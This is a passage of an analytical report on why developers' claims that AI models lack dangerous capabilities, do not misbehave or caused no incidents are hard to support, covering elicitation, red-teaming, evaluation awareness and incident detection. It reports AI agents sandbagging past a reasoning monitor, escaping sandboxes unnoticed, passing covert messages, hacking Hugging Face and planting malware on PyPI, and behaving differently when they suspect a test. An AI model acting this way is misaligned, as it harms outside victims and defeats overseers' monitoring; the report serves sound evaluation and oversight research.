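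A model that fails to do something one way may still reach the same end by another route. In one exercise, OpenAI gave Astra a known browser flaw and asked for a working exploit. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, recalled a different one, and used it to take control of the program. Graders for ExploitGym, a related benchmark, accept only exploits that use the intended flaw, so they would have failed this attempt. That rule makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but a test meant to rule out danger should count any route that works.

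A test can also measure something other than the skill in its title. OpenAI has retired a test in which a model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, but it would be hard to infer much about its ability to design proteins from that score. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%. Some earlier versions of Astra had worked out from the name of a software setting that each set contained exactly one right answer, and a model that knew this and guessed at random would score about 20%, against a threshold of 30%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra was the first model it had tested that could design usable proteins within its limits on time and computing.

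Biology evaluations can only use proxy tasks, because no developer could ethically test whether a model can help make and release a weapon. Reviewers made a similar objection to DeepMind's argument about scheming.

The premise about elicitation is hard to establish because a claim of inability needs an upper bound on what the model can do, while test scores are lower bounds, as OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card. Testers can get closer to an upper bound by using advantages that users lack. They can test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which its developer has not trained to refuse, or train the model further on the task itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, both OpenAI and Anthropic had tested helpful-only versions by mid-2025, but neither reported training a model for a specific dangerous task.

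Budgets can also be too small to support the claim. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* questions an RNA design test that Anthropic used for its CB-2 decision. The model got a million tokens, priced at $50, and a graphics processor. Human participants got two to three hours, at an estimated wage of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and they ask Anthropic to publish how the model's score changes with a larger budget. If the score leveled off as the budget grew, readers could trust the result more.

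A developer can reasonably reply that elicitation needn't be perfect if the model falls far enough short of the dangerous level, but this requires an estimate of how much more capability someone else could elicit. On RE-Bench, METR's score was 2.4 times Anthropic's, so a model that scored half the dangerous level on that test would not have been safely below it.

The model may also not have tried. Testers can see in the transcripts if it refused, as in the 60-question test, or gave up early. Deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, is harder to spot. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded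 that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

That experiment tested what Astra can do when instructed, and it is not evidence that the model sandbags without being told to. But it means a low score on a capability test now supports a claim of inability only if the developer has separate reasons to think the model isn't sandbagging.

The threshold matters because anyone who picks it after seeing the score can set it just above that score. Developers also revise their tests between models. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one set of biology questions had become too easy to rule anything out. For Claude 4, it did not repeat this caveat and reported only that its models were below the threshold. In 2026, OpenAI said it might retire two of the three biology tests on which Astra had exceeded the High threshold, because models may have reached the top of the tests' useful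 range. Retiring a test for this reason can be right, but a dangerous model would also score near the top. OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway, so the choice did not affect its classification.

Suppose each of the four premises has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others and of whether the model is dangerous. There is then a 66% chance that all four hold. If the test detects the capability exactly when all four hold, a dangerous model has a 34% chance of passing. Passing the test would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous only about threefold, no matter how many tasks the testers set.

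A false premise in an argument that a capability is absent doesn't prove that the capability is present. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 scores were misleadingly low, but Stein-Perlman thinks the model did lack dangerous hacking abilities. If so, Meta's conclusion was true even though the test couldn't support it.

### What the 2025 reports left out

Stein-Perlman's complaint about unexplained conclusions concerned the reports for OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

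OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It published four biology tests, and o3 matched or beat the human experts on three of them. OpenAI thought the fourth test was close to its ceiling because o3 did so well on it. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what score would have put it above. It also said that its models didn't do well enough on professional-level hacking exercises, though one model, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them.

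Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three of its simulated computer networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten two of them, so Opus 4's results must have been high, but Anthropic ruled out dangerous capabilities without giving figures. DeepMind's reported hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its models lacked the capability, although neither company published a threshold.

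In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. Of the 23 criteria they scored, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

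These omissions can change how a reader sees the results. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the humans had taken a harder version of one test, which makes the model look better by comparison. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and found an improvement that the easier version had not shown, with o3 scoring 44% and o1 35%.

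Reed and colleagues assessed the companies' reports and do not argue that any model was more dangerous than its developer said. They chose three of the most detailed reports available, so their results may make the industry as a whole look better than it is. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. They ask only that developers publish beforehand an indicative list of results that would suggest a higher risk.

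Anthropic partly explained its decision on Sonnet 4 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 did substantially better on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, while Sonnet 4's gains were more modest. This comparison ranks the two models but doesn't show how far either was from the threshold.

OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra is better because it gives a numerical threshold for every biology test. Three of the four thresholds for the High level are based on the score of a human expert at about the 80th percentile. Readers can dispute these thresholds, which was impossible when OpenAI published none.

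### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is the clearest example of the shift from claiming that a model lacks dangerous biological capabilities to relying on safeguards. Anthropic's policy defines increasingly strict sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It requires ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

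Anthropic had not decided whether Opus 4 met that description. The company's tests, listed in a summary of its *System card* (2025), included trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon and questions about virology and DNA synthesis. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and applied the protections as a precaution. These protections included classifiers to block a narrow range of harmful answers and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model.

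The policy made this step easier because it put the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a rule under which the company must move up a level if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. On a plain reading, that rule already covered Opus 4, although Anthropic presented the decision as a voluntary precaution.

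At the same time, Anthropic made an absence claim about Opus 4 by ruling out the need for ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that its current policy still had no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy and changed how the levels worked. That answers the charge that Anthropic broke a current rule, but it doesn't help outsiders check whether Opus 4 was below a level that had no public definition.

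OpenAI briefly went through the same stage with Astra's hacking abilities. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. By then the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

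Those attacks settled the question in 25 days because a success can prove that a capability is present. In biology, the equivalent success would be a weapon, so a developer can't settle it the same way. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* makes the related point that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than hacking, where the warning signs were relatively clear.

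### Refuting "not ruled out"

"We cannot rule it out" describes the developer's evidence as well as the model. To refute it, a sceptic would have to show that the evidence does rule the capability out, which means proving an absence. A developer who claims that the model is safe has the same problem. If the sceptic runs another thousand tests and finds nothing, the developer can always answer that better elicitation might have revealed the capability. Researchers and companies may also gain attention from alarming statements that nobody can disprove.

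The defence of "not ruled out" is that one mistake would be much worse than the other. Protecting a harmless model uses some extra computing and blocks some biologists' legitimate questions, while leaving a dangerous model unprotected could kill many people. Anthropic also argued that its next models would probably need the protections anyway, so using them early would give it time to fix their faults. It offered exemptions to vetted users and said it might remove the protections if further testing cleared Opus 4.

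A critic can object that this reasoning has no stopping point. Each new model is likely to be more capable than the last, and the tests that might clear it keep becoming too easy. If a company doesn't say what evidence would lead it to lift its restrictions, they can last forever without anyone having shown they were necessary. Anthropic said it might lift its restrictions, but its announcement didn't name a result that would lead it to do so.

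In principle, a developer can use a simple rule to decide when to remove safeguards. If safeguards cost c and would prevent harm worth h from a model with the capability, the developer should use them while the probability that the model has it is above c/h. When h is a thousand times c, that means keeping them until the probability falls below 1 in 1,000. But for the worst harms h is enormous, and no feasible amount of testing may be enough to bring the probability below c/h. In that case, the critic is right that the safeguards would never go away.

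How much that matters depends on how burdensome the safety measure is. A permanent filter on a narrow set of questions about weapons is tolerable even if it proves unnecessary. Withholding a useful model from everyone for years on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. Being unable to rule out a capability is a good reason for a company to adopt light measures that it can reverse, but a weaker reason to adopt burdensome ones.

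Developers can also say what evidence would change their minds. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but says this might change after further studies of whether people using the model do better in a real laboratory. Such studies are slow and expensive, and one with too few participants would prove little, but they at least give sceptics a way to prove their case.

A finding that a model has not crossed a capability threshold can be as hard to overturn as a finding that a capability has not been ruled out. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that when a threshold describes a finished weapon, a developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to say that a model has crossed it, but only one missing or uncertain step to say that it hasn't. This biases the verdict towards "not crossed" even if everyone acts in good faith. The author suggests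 adding warning levels based on measurable things, such as how much faster people complete a task with the model, or how often an expert has to correct it. Saying that a model is below a warning level would still be a claim of absence, but about something a tester could observe.

Anthropic's policy has also moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, the version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment suits uncertain evidence better. It may also be harder to refute, because a single test result can contradict a claim about a threshold but rarely an overall judgement.

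### Which capabilities developers still call absent

In their 2026 system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer claim that their strongest models cannot help novices with known biological weapons. The remaining claims of absence mostly concern more advanced capabilities, namely helping experts create novel weapons and automating AI research.

OpenAI based its claim that GPT-6 Astra was below the Critical level in biology on four prediction tests. Where OpenAI reported scores for both the main model and a helpful-only version, the table gives the better one.

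| What the model had to predict | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How mutations change a human protein's activity | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a virus and its bacterial host's DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | not given |

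Astra missed all four thresholds, three of them by a wide margin. This is better evidence than most of the 2025 reports offered, because at least three of the tests used unpublished laboratory data and OpenAI stated the thresholds. But OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. It based them partly on internal discussion and, for three of the tests, on a survey of 14 outside experts. On the virus shell test, a simple existing program scores 0.288, and Astra's score was about three-quarters of the way from there to the threshold.

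OpenAI also claimed that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement. The model scored 78% on a test of finding bugs in 41 of OpenAI's own research experiments. The bugs had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI said that this score was below its threshold, but did not give the threshold in the accompanying text. Ten weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. Its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, stayed below High. This doesn't refute the September claim, which was about an earlier model, but anyone who took that claim to describe OpenAI's technology in general would have been out of date by November. Both GPT-6.2 models reached Critical in cybersecurity but not in biology.

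Anthropic's main claim of an absent capability in biology is that its models do not reach CB-2. The outside reviewers who questioned the RNA test agreed that this was probably true of Claude Mythos 5.1, but they were less satisfied with the evidence. Much of it came from experts judging the model's ideas and advice. There were possibly fewer than ten of these experts, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of these capabilities, although it had given outside testers a similar version of the model to check for other risks. By contrast, OpenAI had SecureBio test Astra with its safeguard classifiers switched off.

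On AI research, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. For Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic relied partly on comparison, noting in its *System Card* (2026) that the model was less capable than others it had already released. Such comparisons save a lot of testing, and they are sound if the stronger model lacks the capability. But if testers failed to draw out what the stronger model could do, the conclusion about the weaker model depends on the same mistake.

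## "The testers found nothing": red teams and behaviour audits

"The model cannot do X" is a claim about the most a model could do if it tried, whereas "the model does not do X" is a claim about how it behaves. A model that can write a computer virus may still refuse to, and whether it refuses can depend on who asks and how. The two claims therefore need different tests. Evaluators can measure an ability by telling the model exactly what to do and giving it as much help as possible. To learn whether it attacks other people's computers without being told to, they need a situation that resembles real use.

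Red teams try to provoke bad behaviour. Behaviour audits test the model in many realistic situations, often with a second model judging the transcripts. Neither method has a fixed list of questions to complete, so the significance of finding nothing depends on how hard the testers looked, how skilled they were, what access they had and when they stopped.

### Stopping, access and skill

A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a forty-fold increase. Testers who spent only one hour on each model would probably have found a universal jailbreak for the older one and none for the newer one, even though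 both were vulnerable.

Limited access similarly restricts what a search can find. Outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A clean result on the final version doesn't cover earlier versions that company staff were already using.

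The reliability of an automated audit depends partly on how well its monitoring program detects misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to the Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. An audit that relied on this monitor would have recorded those escapes as clean runs.

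### Why hours and prompts do not measure coverage

Coverage is the share of possible failures that testers have tried to trigger. An engineer testing ordinary software can at least check which lines of code have run. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, and red-teamers may spend their thousandth hour on a variation of an idea that failed in the tenth.

Anthropic ran two exercises on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block help with weapons. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, for rewards of up to $15,000, and found none. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for about a week. Nearly twice as many people took part (339), but they spent only about a quarter more time (an estimated 3,700 hours). Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal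 jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The comparison is imperfect, because the later version also refused fewer harmless questions and may have been easier to break.

A hundred adaptive prompts from one expert share that expert's blind spots, so they count as one trial. It therefore makes more sense to count testers than hours or prompts. A second trial requires a different person to start from scratch.

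Counted this way, the first exercise was at most 183 trials, and fewer if the participants shared ideas. By the rule of three, it ruled out a success rate above about 1.6% among similar people making a similar effort. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of 0.3%, well below that limit. If 0.3% had been the true rate, there would have been a 58% chance that all 183 people failed, so the clean result is compatible with the later success. But a developer who had concluded from the first exercise that no universal jailbreak existed would have been wrong, since at that rate about three in every thousand such attackers would be expected to find one.

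Testers who find flaws can get some idea of how many they have missed. If two teams working separately find 20 and 15 flaws, and 10 are the same, the total is probably around 30. If both teams find nothing, there is no overlap to measure, so they can't estimate what they missed this way.

### What Anthropic's audits missed

More tests of the same kind don't help if none of them cover the situations where the problem occurs. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

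The audits had picked up milder forms of the same faults. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic later built a scenario with the conditions that earlier audits had left out, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Running the old scenarios ten times as often would probably still have missed this behaviour.

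Evaluators can find a behaviour before release if they know what to look for. After the incidents, UK AISI built simulated exercises to test for this behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made such attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. But evaluators needed a real failure to think of this test, and Anthropic thinks its own tests probably have other gaps.

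This matters because developers use their audits to support broader arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". The incidents give readers a reason to assume that the assessment has a lower detection rate, but they don't refute the claim, since the worst behaviour appeared in unusual conditions and was not pervasive. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents.

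### When the model recognises the test

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5, took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of Anthropic's new exercises. They did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

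Test recognition is now very common. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated (relayed by 凤凰网科技). This counts every run in which the thought came up, even if it changed nothing. Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own audits, where an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state looked for signs that test recognition had shaped a substantive choice. Such signs appeared in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The forum contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much those choices changed or in which direction.

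A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic found internal signs of this suspicion in about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

If a model can recognise tests, a clean result can provide almost no evidence that it is safe. Suppose an unsafe model would do harm in 20% of ordinary runs but behaves well whenever it suspects a test, which it does in 96% of test runs. It will then do harm in only 0.8% of test runs. Twenty independent test runs would all be clean 85% of the time, compared with 1% if the model never suspected a test. A model that never does harm would pass every time, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. This is a hypothetical worst case, because a model can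 suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

Apollo Research faced this problem with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model recognised tests so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

Experiments show that models can behave differently when they recognise a test, though not always better. OpenAI and Apollo trained models to stop acting covertly. Covert behaviour fell in their tests, but the models also became more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose again. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

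*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the evaluation shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. The tests covered how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, so they are weak evidence about a model that is hiding something. But they show that evaluators can't assume models behave better in tests than in real use, and have to measure the difference for each kind of behaviour.

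A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens a bad result less than a clean one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked targets in simulations even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation.

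### The Evaluation Differential

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a way to decide which claims still hold when a model behaves differently under test. They define the evaluation differential, ED, as P_T − P_D, where P_T is the average score for some behaviour when a task looks like a test and P_D is the average when the same task looks like ordinary use.

Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of ordinary runs. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the rate in ordinary runs is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. The developer's claim is false, although the test seemed to support it. Any gap over five points would make the claim false.

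A single average can't show how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use. One model might always show a behaviour in tests and never in use, while another shows it half the time in both. Over an equal mix of test-like and ordinary runs, both would score 50%, even though the gap between test and use is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. Most red-team exercises include only test-like runs, so their scores give even less information about ordinary use.

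What a claim can survive depends on its form:

| Form of claim | Example | What remains when tests and use differ |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "The model attacked an outside system in our test" | The claim stands for the conditions tested |
| Upper bound | "It does this no more often in use than in our test" | The claim stands if testers have verified that the test brings out more of the behaviour than use does |
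| Rate | "It does this in 5% of tasks" | The result narrows the plausible range but doesn't support the exact figure |
| Threshold | "It does this in under 10% of tasks in use" | The developer withdraws the claim about use if the gap would push the rate over the limit |
| Any form, with a gap nobody can estimate | "It does not do this" | The claim counts as weakened until somebody gets better evidence |

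The claims a developer most wants to make after a clean audit are usually in the lower half of the table, while a tester who has caught the model misbehaving needs only the claim in the first row.

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this into an audit procedure called TRACE. The auditor writes down the exact claim, the threshold and the model version, then builds test-like and ordinary-looking versions of the same tasks. Independent raters try to tell the two apart without labels. The auditor runs both versions, compares the results, and removes suspected giveaways one at a time to see which matter. The final report gives both the original claim and the narrower one that the evidence supports.

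The proposed procedure has so far been applied only to published accounts of earlier tests, by Vishwarupe and colleagues. Models may detect clues that human raters miss, and developers may train them on the known clues without changing how they behave elsewhere. If the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, the audit may also support whatever the developer had already planned to say.

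Red teams face a more basic obstacle because a specially built attack scenario may have no counterpart in ordinary use, and without one the auditor can't estimate the differential. Rare harms are also hard to audit this way, because comparing two low rates takes very many runs. TRACE is therefore most useful for behaviour that is fairly common and occurs in everyday tasks.

### What a clean report may conclude

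Anthropic words its clean result carefully in the summary of its September system card: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." To weigh this result, readers need to know who searched, for how long and with what access.

METR (2026) supplied much of this context in its summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. Its observations dated from 23 September and relied on access to Anthropic's API and some information from the company. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. UK AISI was similarly careful in a report on models that cheat in tests. It checked its monitor against examples of cheating identified by hand, and presented the number of cases it detected as a lower bound.

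An overclaimed sentence might read: "Extensive red-teaming confirmed that the model does not attack systems outside its task." With invented figures, a version that the evidence could support would be:

> In August we ran 200 simulated hacking exercises, based on 20 scenarios, on the version we plan to release, with its safeguards switched off. Our monitor flagged no attack on a system outside the task. The same monitor had caught 45 of 50 attacks that we planted in other transcripts. In 150 of the 200 runs, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and we have not compared its behaviour in these runs with its behaviour in real use. Every scenario could be completed by permitted means. We stopped testing on a date we had set beforehand.

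This is longer and less reassuring, but more useful. A reader who knows there were 20 scenarios won't treat the exercise as 200 independent trials. The sentence about permitted solutions might prompt an outsider to ask how the model behaves when no permitted solution exists, a situation Anthropic's audits had left out. Testers can't list every condition they failed to think of, but they can describe the ones they tried in enough detail for others to notice what is missing.

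## "No incident occurred": claims that rest on detection and reporting

A red team at least goes looking for trouble. When a developer says that its models have caused no incident, there may have been no search at all, only a lack of complaints. "No incident occurred" can stand for any of five statements:

1. Nothing happened.
2. Nobody detected anything.
3. Nothing that anyone detected met the definition of an incident.
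4. Nobody reported an incident to the body that collects such reports.
5. Nobody published an account of one.

The public mostly wants to know whether anything happened, but can usually check only whether anyone has published something. An event reaches the public record only if somebody notices it, understands what it is, decides that it counts as an incident, reports it, and makes the report public.

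Some events become public through channels other than mandatory reporting. OpenAI published an account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, although California said the attack fell below its reporting threshold. Journalists can also uncover events. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes how Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May 2026, which the company had not disclosed.

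### How much silence is worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models caused a serious incident last year. The company would detect such an incident 30% of the time, and would report it half the time if it did. An incident would then come to light only 15% of the time, so silence would follow 85% of the time. If nothing happened, silence is certain, provided that nobody files a false report. The probability of an incident, given silence, is

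(0.20 × 0.85) / (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 1) = 17.5%.

A year without a report has barely changed the observer's estimate. Better detection and reporting make silence more informative:

| Detection | Reporting once detected | Chance that an incident comes to light | Probability of an incident after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 27% | 15.4% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 12.1% |
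| 90% | 90% | 81% | 4.5% |

If the company detects only 30% of incidents, even perfect reporting would leave a 14.9% probability that an incident occurred when none was reported. A law that makes companies report the incidents they know about therefore does little to make the absence of a report better evidence that no incident occurred, unless companies also look for incidents.

A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence against many incidents than against one. If ten incidents happened, and each had an independent 15% chance of becoming known, all ten would stay hidden only about 20% of the time. But incidents at one company often stay hidden for the same reason, such as nobody reading a certain set of logs, and then ten can stay hidden as easily as one.

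Few published figures show how much companies detect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The monitors were therefore first to report at most 62% of the known incidents. Their share of all incidents would be lower, because the study could not count those that neither people nor monitors noticed.

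### The attack that the victim found first

The attack on Hugging Face shows how an event can set off alarms without anyone recognising it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in its training runs began leaving each other notes in May 2026 in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the company provided for them. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw some of this activity, as well as agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

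On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a hacking test, and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders followed up on another alert and discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the compromised system offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a different flaw to reach the internet.

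They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The company noticed within days, using a language model to pick out real threats among its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the attack to a swarm of autonomous AI agents. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, but didn't know which model had powered the agents.

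OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with the Hugging Face attack the next day, and announced this on 21 July. The attack had been public for four days before OpenAI learned that its own models had carried it out. On 17 July, OpenAI's incident managers could have said in good faith that they knew of no such attack by its models.

OpenAI had better access to the evidence than Hugging Face, so access alone doesn't explain the delay. The alerts came from a test in which the models were supposed to be hacking, which probably made them look less alarming. In its report, OpenAI says that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster reaction. When staff see an alert and misjudge it, the public record is the same as if there had been no alert.

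*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers only 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warning signs in May. The three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Mission Local reports that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how effectively it investigated the attack. Their report therefore can't establish whether OpenAI should have known earlier.

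### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for up to three months before it checked.

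None of the three victim organisations had raised the alarm when Anthropic contacted them on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, a Claude model had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public registry of packages for the Python programming language. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone at PyPI knew the malware came from an AI developer's test.

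Anthropic's count of three soon proved too low. It had used AI agents to find the transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agents had missed a batch. Anthropic later explained that its staff came across the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. The batch contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

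SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled the machine it was meant to attack by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. This made the exercise impossible to complete. The model tried to give up, but a fault in the test prevented it. It then reached the internet, gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its computing budget ran out.

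The July search failed because its coverage was incomplete. A search can catch every incident in the records it examines and still miss incidents in other records. Its overall detection rate is roughly the share of incidents that are in the records it covers, multiplied by its detection rate within those records. If 90% of incidents are in the records searched, and the search catches 95% of those, it finds about 86% of all incidents. Readers can't work out this rate from the number of runs searched alone, even when that number is as large as 141,006.

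After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

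This is much stronger evidence than the July search, but the initial scan set aside 98% of the transcripts, so an incident that left none of the expected traces would not have reached the review stage. The conclusion also does not rule out less severe incidents.

An AI reviewer can make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. New monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the PyPI incident when Anthropic tested them, because Claude Mythos 5 had argued so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. The wide search did find that incident, but Anthropic already knew about it by then. The search might have missed an unknown incident with an equally persuasive transcript.

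### One contractor, four announcements

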